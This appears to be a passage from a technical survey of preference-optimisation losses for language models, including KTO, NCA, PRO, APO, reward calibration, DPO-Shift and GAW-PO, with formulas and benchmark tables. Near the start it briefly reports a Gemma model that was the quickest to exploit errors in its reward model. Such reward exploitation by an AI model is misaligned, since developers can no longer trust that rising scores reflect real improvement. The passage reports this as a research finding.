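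In the language experiment, Gemma 2B, a small pretrained model, generated four answers to each of about 500,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. The best two counted as accepted and the worst two as rejected. Training on both kinds raised the reward faster than training on either alone, and did about as well as DPO trained on the best and worst answers. Training on rejected answers alone also raised the reward, provided β was greater than 1 − α. Training on accepted answers alone was stable at every β tested.

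GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on new prompts. But the version that used both kinds of answer was also the quickest to exploit errors in the reward model, and its win rate dropped partway through training.

The results were similar in the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies learn to walk, run or handle objects. For each situation, the model proposed four actions, and a separate network ranked them by estimated value. The model learned well from accepted actions alone, rejected actions alone, or both, but training on rejected actions alone needed a β above 1 and could collapse quickly without the KL term. Training on both generally worked best with a β above 0.5.

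A third experiment trained a simulated robot arm to stack objects, using 140,000 recorded attempts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues labelled only the actions in the first 40,000, which included many bad ones, and compared combinations of three losses:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all the data | 24 |
| Accepted actions | 27 |
| Imitating all the data, plus accepted actions | 26 |
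| Imitating all the data, minus rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Here, imitating all the data plays the role of the KL term. The rejected actions made by far the largest difference, though the researchers acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

None of these experiments tests what happens when labels ignore the difficulty of the prompt. Although the losses treated each response separately, the labels came from comparisons. The labels for Gemma came from ranking answers to the same prompt, and those in the Control Suite came from ranking actions in the same situation. In the stacking task, a label showed whether an action was better than the average for its situation.

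### KTO and its moving reference point

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) accepts labels of single responses from any mix of prompts. It borrows from prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and become less sensitive further away from it. Let r = z − z^ref be the change in a response's log-likelihood since the start of training. In the form used by *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the losses are

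- good response: λ_D (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- bad response: λ_U (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the model and its reference. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) defines it as an average over all prompts in the dataset. It starts at zero and rises as the model moves away from the reference. If we hold it constant during a step, the upward push on a good response and the downward push on a bad one are both

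λβσ(u)(1 − σ(u)), with u = β(r − z₀),

where λ is λ_D or λ_U. The push is strongest when r equals z₀ and fades on both sides. NPO's push on a rejected response, by contrast, fades only as the response becomes less likely.

The constants λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With 100 bad examples for each good one, a developer can make λ_D 100 times larger than λ_U to give both groups the same total weight. The reference point corrects for the model's overall drift, but not for differences between prompts. At the start of training, KTO pushes a good answer to the easy prompt described above with the same strength as a good answer to the hard one.

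*KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of methods that use pairs. It also concludes that no single loss is best everywhere, because each loss's assumptions suit some settings better than others.

One such assumption concerns responses to which the model assigns very low probability. KTO gives almost no weight to a good response whose likelihood has fallen far below the reference point. This can help if the label is wrong, but it hurts if the label is right and training on other examples caused the fall. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) trained Pythia-6.9B with KTO on the HH-RLHF conversations. Its average response grew from 114 to 236 tokens, while its win rate fell by 6.6 points. They suggest that the low weight on such responses caused this decline, but they did not test the explanation directly.

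### Noise contrastive alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, turn preference training into a guessing game about one response at a time. Someone draws a response from either the best model or the reference model, and the task is to say which. The trained model's guess is σ(βr), so a response that has become more likely since the start counts as evidence for the best model. For a preference pair, the loss of noise contrastive alignment (NCA) is

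−log σ(βr_w) − ½ log σ(−βr_w) − ½ log σ(−βr_l).

The chosen response appears twice, once with an upward push and once with a weaker downward one. The two weights are

d_w = β(1 − (3/2)σ(βr_w)) and d_l = ½βσ(βr_l).

The chosen weight reaches zero when σ(βr_w) is ⅔, so βr_w = log 2, or about 0.69. Beyond this point the loss pushes the chosen response's likelihood back down. The 2 is the number of responses, and with K responses and one clear winner, the same calculation gives log K. If the reference model had only K equally likely answers, the best model would make the winner K times as likely. But the loss sets the target for the rise in log-likelihood at log K divided by β. With two responses and β = 0.1, that is 6.9, which makes the chosen response about 1,000 times as likely.

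The table compares the weights for β = 0.1 and λ = 1. They are given as multiples of β/4, which every weight equals at the start of training.

| Change in log-likelihood | KTO, z₀ = 0 | KTO, z₀ = 20 | NCA, chosen | NCA, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 3.96 | 0.01 |
| −20 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 3.28 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| +7 | 0.89 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 1.34 |
| +20 | 0.42 | 1 | −1.28 | 1.76 |

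If a good response's log-likelihood falls by 50, NCA pushes it up almost four times as hard as at the start, while KTO barely pushes it up at all. NCA's stronger push counters displacement well, but it also makes NCA more sensitive to wrong labels.

NCA scores each response separately but still needs several responses to each prompt, because it sets the coefficients in its loss by comparing their rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that NCA's ideal score equals the scaled reward minus a specific constant for each prompt. In DPO that constant can take any value, because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. NCA has to estimate it, and the estimate is rough with only two responses per prompt.

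They compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning problems. The table shows average scores on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics:

| Model | Before (%) | DPO (%) | NCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The chosen responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. Only the larger model had already trained on UltraInteract's chosen responses, so ordinary fine-tuning might have produced part of the smaller model's gain. The comparison on the larger model is therefore more informative, and there NCA mainly avoided the damage that DPO caused. For general instructions, where the data contains no ideal answer, Chen and colleagues think DPO may be the better choice.

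### Density-ratio losses

The guessing game estimates a density ratio, which is the number of times more likely one distribution is than another to produce a response. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, describe a family of preference losses built on such ratios. It extends Bregman preference optimisation, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both methods use a ratio for a pair,

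R = e^(−βm),

where m is the margin. For the best model, R equals the odds that a person prefers the rejected response. Training brings the model's R closer to the odds in the data, and a convex function h determines how the loss measures the distance between them. One choice of h gives the DPO loss. Another, from Kim and colleagues, gives both responses the weight

β(R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ))/s,

where λ and s are settings. With λ = 0.5 and s = 4, this starts at the same value as DPO's weight. When βm is −2, so that the model has the order wrong, it is 5.1β, compared with 0.88β for DPO.

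Nguyen and colleagues want this extra strength for pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. But the weight also grows when the model ranks the pair correctly. At βm = 5, it is about 3β, while DPO's is 0.007β. Only recorded preferences in the opposite direction can then offset the gradient, so a pair whose labels all agree has no finite optimum.

These losses are contrastive and constrain the absolute likelihoods no more than DPO does. BSO uses a label that marks each response as safe or unsafe, but only to modify the pairs. It swaps the two responses if only the chosen one is unsafe, drops the pair if both are unsafe, and adds a margin if only the rejected one is unsafe.

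### Splitting the DPO loss

Guo and colleagues found a way to extend DPO itself to single responses. Their starting point is easiest to see for one pair, where the loss splits exactly into two parts:

−log σ(βm) = −βm/2 + ρ(βm), with ρ(u) = −½ log σ(u) − ½ log σ(−u).

The first part is the fixed sum of the positive and negative terms, multiplied by β/2. The second part grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. Swapping the two responses doesn't change it, so it doesn't depend on which one people preferred.

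Averaged over many pairs, the first part becomes −β times the average of s(y) log π(y), where s(y) is the probability that response y beats a random alternative, minus ½. Each response now has its own score, which a developer can replace with a good-or-bad label of ±½ or a numerical rating.

The second part is a regulariser that can apply to any two responses, including unjudged ones. Over all possible pairs, it is lowest only when the model equals its reference. The usual DPO implementation applies it only to the labelled pair, where it restricts the gap between the two likelihoods but not their level. Guo and colleagues attribute DPO's under-specification to leaving out the other pairs. They prove that with the full regulariser, the ratio of model probability to reference probability is the same for all unjudged responses, higher for good responses and lower for bad ones.

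No computer can go through all possible responses. Their method, proximalised preference optimisation (PRO), therefore treats all unjudged responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is whatever the labelled responses leave over. For long responses this is so close to 1 that its change is negligible, and the researchers set its score to zero in all reported experiments. The loss for a pair then becomes

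−log σ(βm) + ρ(βr_w) + ρ(βr_l).

In practice, PRO adds a penalty to DPO for each response's own drift from the reference model. In the DPO-Positive example, β was 0.1, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses had fallen by 10 and 30. DPO gave both responses a weight of 0.012, raising the chosen one and lowering the rejected one. PRO's weights are 0.035 for the chosen response and −0.033 for the rejected one, and the negative weight means that PRO raises the rejected response too. For an isolated pair, PRO's loss is lowest when the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 7.6 and the rejected one's has fallen by 7.6.

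This restores the level of the labelled responses, but the loss still does not change when probability moves from one unjudged response to another. Guo and colleagues argue that this matters less because most unjudged responses start out extremely unlikely.

They trained a version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. PRO-P uses the pairs, while PRO-B splits them into separate responses with good or bad labels. The table shows each method's best results over several values of β, with the AlpacaEval 2 win rate corrected for length:

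| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO-P | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |
| PRO-B | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 |

PRO-B did as well as PRO-P without using the pairing in its loss. But each prompt still contributed one good and one bad response, so easy prompts could not dominate the good examples.

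A harder test removed 99% of the good responses from the HH-RLHF data and gave the remaining ones extra weight. With the settings that had worked on the full data, Pythia-6.9B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 5.6% when trained with PRO-B and 22.6% with KTO, and both models produced repetitive nonsense. Raising β didn't help. Raising α, the strength of PRO's regulariser, from 2.5 to 17.5 increased PRO-B's win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it had reached on the full data with the default α. When 99% of the bad responses were removed instead, both methods won 48% to 49% of comparisons without retuning. Like PMPO, PRO-B needed a much stronger regulariser to learn mostly from bad examples.

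### Choosing the direction of each push

All these methods assume that a response labelled good should become more likely. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that this depends on the model. If the chosen response deserves 8 out of 10 and the model's usual answers deserve 9, imitating the chosen response makes the model worse. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore has two versions:

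- APO-zero: −σ(βr_w) + σ(βr_l)
- APO-down: σ(βr_w) − σ(β(r_w − r_l))

APO-zero suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own. It pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, each with the same weight as KTO with z₀ = 0. APO-down suits chosen responses that are worse than the model's own, and it pushes both responses down while widening the gap between them. At the start of training, the upward and downward forces on the chosen response cancel exactly. As the gap grows, the upward force weakens first.

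The researchers tested both versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four sets of preference pairs, which used the same 32,000 prompts but took their chosen responses from different sources. The table shows the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is an average over 18 checkpoints, measured on the August 2024 version of the test.

| Chosen responses | Fine-tuning on them | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
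|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, mostly weaker | +0.4 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +3.5 |
| The better of two answers by the model | +2.6 | +2.7 | +2.2 | +3.1 |
| The model's answer, revised by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.9 | +2.8 | +4.4 | −3.6 |
| A new answer by GPT-4 Turbo | +2.7 | −4.4 | −12.0 | +0.2 |

The first and third rows fit the theory. APO-down did best with weaker chosen responses, and APO-zero with improved ones. The differences in the second row are no larger than the usual variation between checkpoints. The last row contradicts a simple rule based on quality. The chosen responses were better than the model's own, but APO-zero did great damage and ordinary fine-tuning worked best. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the damage to irrelevant differences between the two responses, such as style, which the model can exploit when the loss also trains on the rejected response.

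APO's central point is that the same answer can be a good example for a weak model and a bad one for a strong model. APO trains on pairs, but this point applies even more to single labels. Training on a thumbs-up collected for one model may make its successor's answers worse.

### A test on speech

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, compared two losses that score responses separately, APO-zero and NCA, with two pure contrasts. The contrasts were DPO and WPO, which gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce. The trained models generate speech as a sequence of tokens. In each pair, the rejected response was the model's own speech, and the chosen one was either a human recording or the output of a stronger speech model, Qwen3-TTS. The table shows the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong, with β = 0.1:

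| Loss | CosyVoice, human | CosyVoice, synthetic | GPT-SoVITS, human | GPT-SoVITS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.87 | 3.87 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| DPO | 4.59 | 3.27 | 18.12 | 7.54 |
| WPO | 4.81 | 3.22 | 13.03 | 7.59 |
| APO-zero | 3.73 | 3.32 | 11.78 | 6.73 |
| NCA | 3.76 | 3.62 | 9.71 | 7.20 |

With human recordings, the contrastive losses (DPO and WPO) made both models worse, while the separate losses (APO-zero and NCA) did less harm or none. Lowering β to 0.01 for CosyVoice raised the error rate to 29.8% under DPO and 25.6% under WPO, but the rate stayed below 3.8% under APO-zero and NCA. With synthetic speech, DPO and WPO gave CosyVoice slightly lower error rates than APO-zero and NCA did. One difference between the sources is that human recordings lost most of their advantage in clarity when CosyVoice's encoder converted them into tokens, while synthetic speech kept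 its advantage.

All four losses used pairs, so the test is about scoring the chosen and rejected responses separately, not about training on unpaired data. It also shows that keeping the chosen response likely doesn't determine whether training improves the model. DPO improved CosyVoice with synthetic speech even though the chosen recordings became less likely. APO-zero made the human recordings more likely under GPT-SoVITS, but the model's error rate rose from 9.5% to 11.8%.

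## Should the balance between the terms change during training?

A fixed coefficient can work for a pair of responses early in training and fail later, because the gradients change as the model learns. It also applies equally to every token of a rejected response, and a loss on pairs leaves out any other responses developers have sampled. Researchers have tried varying the balance over time, across tokens and across several responses to one prompt.

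### Reward calibration

At every training step, the reward calibration of Chen and colleagues aims for the middle of the allowed range on a logarithmic scale, which is the ratio

d_w/d_l = ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖.

The response with the longer gradient gets the smaller weight, so the upward and downward pushes have the same length, c. If s_w and s_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, the chosen log-likelihood changes at the rate c‖s_w‖(1 − ρ) and the rejected one at −c‖s_l‖(1 − ρ). For a small enough step, the chosen log-likelihood cannot fall and the rejected one cannot rise, however similar the responses are. But both rates approach zero as ρ approaches 1, so the model learns little from pairs of near-identical responses.

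The method modifies the gradients of an existing loss without changing the loss value. It multiplies one of the two gradients by a factor and divides the other by the same factor. For the earlier pair, with gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, DPO's ratio of chosen to rejected weight is 1 and the target is 2, so calibration multiplies the chosen weight by 1.41 and the rejected weight by 0.71. The chosen log-likelihood then rises by 0.28 per unit step instead of falling by 0.6, and the rejected one falls by 0.57 instead of 2.4. The margin grows about half as fast as it does without calibration.

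Measuring gradients through the whole network would be slow, so Chen and colleagues use only the output layer, or the last trainable layers when most of the model is frozen. They also smooth the ratios with a running average because single pairs give noisy values. The correction therefore fits recent pairs on average better than it fits any one pair. Training Mistral 7B took 11.4 hours with calibration and 11 hours without it.

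The largest gains came in runs that had failed without calibration. Besides the 12-point rise for DPO on Mistral 7B, calibration raised the same model's six-benchmark average from 16.53 to 36.34 with DDRO, a loss that scores the two responses separately. Without calibration, the DPO and DDRO models both scored exactly 11.66% on MMLU-Pro, 29.12% on BBH and 22.70% on ARC, three sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. Two models damaged by different losses are unlikely to get identical scores on three tests unless both gave the same default answers. A numerical or evaluation failure seems more likely than gradual harm from falling likelihoods. DDRO's loss contains the term log(2 − e^(r_l)), where r_l is the change in the rejected response's log-likelihood since the start of training. This term is undefined once the response is more than twice as likely as it was at the start, which could easily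 cause a numerical failure.

With the other five losses, calibration changed Mistral's average by −0.05 to +0.39 points. All seven calibrated models scored between 36.20 and 36.44, which suggests that the choice among these losses barely affects the benchmark scores at the low learning rate used. On Qwen2.5-7B, the changes ranged from −0.05 to +1.33.

The results for Pythia-2.8B are better evidence. When DeepSeek V3.2 judged answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the calibrated DPO model had a length-corrected win rate of 70.6% against the baseline. For DIL-BCE, another loss that scores responses separately, it was 51.4%. This difference is expected, because DIL-BCE usually stays within the allowed range by itself. The DPO model's average on four benchmarks also rose from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on how heavily Chen and colleagues smoothed the ratios.

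### Tracing each half of the loss to the final model

Reward calibration assumes that training should preserve the chosen response. Wang and colleagues instead examined the trained model's outputs and measured which half of the loss had led the model to produce them. They call this method endpoint probing.

They first train a model to the end and let it answer a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints. Then they return to checkpoints saved during training and compute

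δ = ∇L_end · ∇L,

where L_end is the average negative log-likelihood of the endpoints and L is the loss under study. A positive δ means that a small training step on L makes the final answers more likely. Gradients add up, so the positive and negative halves of a loss each have their own δ, and the two sum to the value for the full loss. Wang and colleagues compared δ with the actual effect of single steps in DPO and PPO and found an almost perfect correlation.

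In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For new prompts from the same dataset, only the positive half clearly moved the model towards its final answers. For prompts from HH-RLHF, which the model had not trained on, the positive half at first moved the model towards its final answers and the negative half moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed.

Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal, between steps 120 and 150. It persisted when Wang and colleagues sampled the final answers instead of always taking the most likely token. It also appeared when the model wrote new responses for its preference pairs throughout training, so off-policy data cannot be the cause.

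PPO and GRPO showed no such reversal. The half that rewards good answers always moved the model towards its final answers, and the half that penalises bad ones always moved it away from them. In PPO the two effects nearly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues think the negative half keeps the model exploring alternatives. This fits the measurements, although δ does not measure whether the alternatives were better.

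The squeezing effect may explain part of the reversal in DPO. Late in training, rejected responses are often very unlikely, and lowering their probability further shifts probability to the tokens that are already most likely. The endpoints are the model's own final answers and consist largely of such tokens, so the negative half would make them more likely even if they were not especially good. A positive δ is therefore not a sign of quality.

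Wang and colleagues therefore also removed each half at the stage when its δ was negative. Early in training they used only the positive half, and in a separate test they continued from a late DPO checkpoint with only the negative half. Both changes lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, so a half that moves the model away from its final answers can still be useful, perhaps by limiting the other half. But removing one half without strengthening the other weakened the overall update. The late test also left only a penalty on rejected responses, which tends to damage models anyway.

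### Moving weight from the positive to the negative half

The reversal suggested a schedule for DPO, which Wang and colleagues call controlled DPO. Its weights are

d_w = 2(1 − λ)βσ(−βm) and d_l = 2λβσ(−βm),

where λ rises from 0 to 1 over a chosen part of training. Training starts on the chosen responses alone, passes through ordinary DPO at λ = ½ and ends on the rejected responses alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, the change ran from step 100 to step 200.

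GPT-5.5 compared the trained models' answers with those of the same models before preference training. On Qwen3-1.7B, DPO won 72.1% of these comparisons, and a range of alternative schedules won between 83.6% and 87.9%. On Llama 3 8B, DPO won 67.1% and the alternatives won between 69.5% and 77.5%. The gains therefore don't depend on one particular setting. But the win rates aren't corrected for length, so some of the difference could come from GPT-5.5 favouring long answers.

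The schedule's results also seem to conflict with the removal tests. Training on the positive half alone made the model worse early on, yet the schedule starts with the positive half alone and ends with a better model. One difference is that the schedule doubles the remaining half. Another is that the removal test measured the model at that early stage, whereas a period of imitation might help only later, by making the chosen responses more likely before training shifts to the negative half.

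Most of this schedule falls outside the range that reward calibration allows. For the pair with gradient lengths of 1 and 2, the ratio d_w/d_l is within that range only while λ is between 0.29 and 0.38. After that, both responses become less likely. As the rejected response's gradient grows during training, calibration shifts weight towards the chosen response, while controlled DPO shifts weight away from it.

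Wang and colleagues also varied the weight of the negative half in PPO and GRPO, and report gains on every model and task. But for GRPO on a function-calling task, the selected schedule reduced that weight by at most 0.1%, and only periodically. A change this small is unlikely to matter, so random variation or the choice among several schedules probably explains that gain.

### Scaling down the rejected score

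DPO-Shift makes a smaller change to the balance. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's score by a factor f slightly below 1:

−log σ(β(r_w − f r_l)),

where r_w and r_l are the changes in the two log-likelihoods since the start. The rejected weight is f times the chosen weight, so with f = 0.95 the ratio is only 1.05. That would hardly move a pair into its allowed range, but the factor has a second effect, which becomes visible when the score is rearranged:

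r_w − f r_l = fm + (1 − f)r_w.

Unlike DPO's loss, this one also decreases when both responses become more likely by the same amount. If both log-likelihoods fall by 200, the score with f = 0.95 falls by 10 and the loss increases, so the factor discourages training from making both responses less likely.

If f is above 1, the same formula rewards the model for lowering the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses together. Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

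Yang and colleagues prove that lowering f, which weakens the push on the rejected response, raises the chosen response's likelihood relative to a DPO step if the inner product of the two gradients, s_w·s_l, is positive. It widens the margin only if s_w·s_l is also greater than ‖s_l‖². On UltraFeedback's test pairs, the inner product was positive for 71.4%, and the effect on the margin was negative for 81.7%. A smaller f therefore improves both quantities for about 18% of pairs, raises the chosen likelihood but narrows the margin for 53%, and worsens both for 29%. No single f suits every pair, and the paper suggests choosing f separately for each, though it does not test this.

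The effect on likelihood was large. With f = 0.95, the model gave the tokens of held-out chosen responses a typical probability of 22%, compared with 5% under DPO. The effect on answer quality was much smaller. Yang and colleagues tried fixed factors as well as factors that rose to 1 or fell from 1 during training. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, out of 10, with each row below DPO averaging three runs in which the fixed value or the lowest value was 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95:

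| Factor on the rejected score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| Fixed below 1 | 6.51 | 6.78 |
| Rising to 1 | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| Falling from 1 | 6.57 | 6.86 |

A rising factor gives the rejected response more weight over time, as controlled DPO does, and a falling factor gives it less. Whether the factor rose or fell made almost no difference. These schedules change the balance far less than controlled DPO does, so this finding does not refute the controlled DPO results, but it supports neither direction.

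Some settings did better, such as a fixed factor of 0.9 on Llama 3, which scored 6.74. On Qwen2, no fixed factor beat DPO. A separate comparison of answers favoured DPO-Shift when f was close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's chosen answer and considered how close each answer was to it.

### Protecting useful tokens in the rejected response

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients agree with those of chosen responses. This follows from the earlier equations, in which the inner product s_w·s_l pulls the chosen response's probability down. The inner product is a sum with one part for each rejected token, so penalising a token with a large positive part lowers the chosen response's probability most.

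Before training, GAW-PO computes each rejected token's gradient and takes its inner product with two directions, the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair and the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger value is the token's score, s_t. Its weight is

w_t = σ(−s_t / max |s|),

where the maximum runs over the tokens of that rejected response. DPO's loss then multiplies each rejected token's change in log-probability by this weight.

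Suppose a rejected response has three tokens with scores of 2, 0.4 and −1, all from its own pair. Their weights are 0.27, 0.45 and 0.62, which reduce the pull on the chosen response from 1.4 under DPO to about 0.1. Giving all three tokens the average weight would reduce it only to 0.63.

Dividing by the maximum keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so GAW-PO penalizes every token but never applies DPO's full penalty. The average weight in the experiments was 0.489, so the method roughly halves the penalty on the rejected response as well as redistributing it.

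In one example, the prompt asked for a bare JSON array, but the rejected response wrapped the array in code markers. The opening marker got a high weight, and the correctly copied drug names got low ones. In another example, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 preference pairs. To save memory, they measured gradients in a small set of extra parameters attached to the model. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but the weights can be reused. They computed the weights from the model before preference training and kept them fixed during training, even though the gradients change.

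With β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% over 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for DPO and 39.9% for the starting model. GAW-PO did worse than DPO on three of the 11, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 29.8% to DPO's 33.3%. The comparison is uneven because GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. In a separate test where both used the same learning rate, they performed similarly at the larger values of β.

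They differed at small values, which let the model move much further from its reference before the push fades. DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO had its best result. At that setting, Dutulescu and colleagues also tried giving every rejected token the average weight of 0.489, and giving each token a random weight between 0 and 1:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks (%) | HumanEval+, coding (%) |
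|---|---|---|
| Gradient-aligned | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| All 0.489 | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 |

Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 is equivalent to DPO-Shift with f = 0.489, and it was enough to prevent the collapse. Most of the stability therefore comes from a weaker push on the rejected response as a whole. Choosing which tokens to push down less added 2.1 points, and more than half of that gain came from the one coding test. Protecting correct tokens is plausibly most useful in code, where a wrong program can share most of its text with a right one.

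DPO-Shift did poorly on MT-Bench with a factor of 0.5, so the best factor probably depends on β as well as the task.

### Comparing sets of responses

Developers often sample several answers to a prompt, score them all and train on only the best and the worst. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, put the answers into a chosen set and a rejected set and compare the sets. If r is the change in an answer's log-likelihood since the start, each answer gets the strength e^(βr). The loss is −log P, where

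P = (total strength of the chosen set) / (total strength of all answers).

With one answer in each set, this is the DPO loss. With more answers, the chosen and rejected sets each get a total weight of β(1 − P), so the upward and downward weights are still equal, as in DPO. The loss divides each set's weight among its answers in proportion to their strength.

This division suits the rejected set, where it pushes down hardest on the answers that have become most likely. It suits the chosen set less well because it pushes up hardest on the answer that has gained most, and P can approach 1 while other good answers become less likely.

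A second version uses the reward model's scores. Answers above the prompt's mean score form the chosen set, and the rest form the rejected set. The loss then multiplies each answer's strength by e^(αΔ), where Δ is the distance between its score and the mean, and α is a constant. Suppose four answers score 9, 6, 4 and 1, and α is 0.5. At the start of training, the best answer gets 82% of the upward weight and the worst gets 82% of the downward weight. As α grows, the method approaches DPO on the best and worst answers, so it is a compromise between using all the answers equally and discarding the middle ones.

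The weighting can also weaken training on a prompt with one outstanding answer. If the scores are 9, 3, 2 and 2, the extra factor raises P from 0.25 to 0.63 before the model has learned anything, which halves the total weight on each side.

Gupta and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback's existing responses. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, all in per cent:

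| Training | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 18.5 |
| DPO on all possible pairs | 14.9 | 16.3 | 8.8 | 13.7 |
| One chosen answer against several rejected | 15.2 | 17.3 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Sets, unweighted | 18.4 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Sets, weighted by distance from the mean | 20.3 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

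Adding more answers did not help by itself, since DPO on all pairs did worse than ordinary DPO. Comparing sets of answers raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 1.5 to 1.8 points, and the weighting added about the same amount. Neither made a clear difference on Arena-Hard.

The gains look larger when the model writes its own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 49.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after training on unweighted sets and 52.1% with weighting, against 40.3% with DPO. But Gupta and colleagues took the DPO figure from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues, so the models may have trained on different answers and labels. In Gupta and colleagues' own experiments, the win rate rose steadily as the number of answers per prompt increased from two to eight. Sets take longer to process than pairs, but on Mistral 7B, training on sets also beat DPO when both had the same training time.

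## Which signal does most of the work in experiments?

Most training runs combine several signals, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. PMPO's experiments showed that a model can learn from accepted samples alone or, with a strong enough KL term, from rejected samples alone. Endpoint probing suggested that the two halves of a loss can swap roles within one run. Other researchers have separated the signals into different models, training runs or loss terms. Their results differ, partly because their models had learned different amounts beforehand and their labels differed in quality.

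### What wrong answers add to a multiple-choice test

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained two models from the same starting point, the first on correct answers to test questions and the second on wrong answers to the same questions. They used the positive term for both, so the second model became more likely to give wrong answers. To choose an answer to a new question, they subtracted each option's log-likelihood under the second model from its log-likelihood under the first.

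One of their science questions asks which substance is a compound. Suppose the first model gives "table salt" (right) a log-likelihood of −6 and "salt water" (wrong) −5, so it alone would choose the wrong answer. If the second model gives them −7 and −3, subtracting its values from the first model's gives scores of +1 and −2, and the right answer scores higher. This score is the logarithm of π_w/π_l, the ratio that also appears in the formula for DPO's ideal model.

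The table shows accuracy on the science questions in ARC and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text about everyday activities:

| Model | Training | ARC (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 60.0 | 83.2 |
| | Correct answers | 66.3 | 84.7 |
| | Correct and wrong answers | 81.2 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | None | 63.7 | 84.6 |
| | Correct answers | 64.1 | 83.6 |
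| | Correct and wrong answers | 80.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None | 52.2 | 73.1 |
| | Correct answers | 54.9 | 72.5 |
| | Correct and wrong answers | 73.2 | 90.7 |

Most of the gain came early. With Mistral 7B on ARC, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more updates and raised accuracy by nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the model trained on correct answers with the untrained one, so that only wrong answers contributed to training, the learning curve looked much the same. Since a few hundred wrong answers contain little scientific information, they conclude that the model already knew most of the right answers and learned to tell them apart from plausible mistakes.

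Wrong answers helped most when they were options from the same question, but even unrelated text, such as HellaSwag endings paired with science questions, raised accuracy to about 70%, above the 66% from correct answers alone. On new questions, the model trained on wrong options made other wrong options much more likely and correct answers less likely, although it had never seen a correct answer in training. The model trained on correct answers hardly lowered the likelihood of wrong options.

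These gains may overstate what wrong answers teach about the subject. A test's wrong options share the habits of whoever wrote them, and a model can learn to recognise those habits. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, because a language model wrote its wrong endings. The benefit from unrelated text also suggests that subtracting a second model's log-likelihood may cancel a preference for phrases that are common whatever the question. Since neither model was trained with a negative term, the experiment measures the information in wrong answers but doesn't test whether lowering their probability is a good way to use it.

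### Learning only from successes or only from failures

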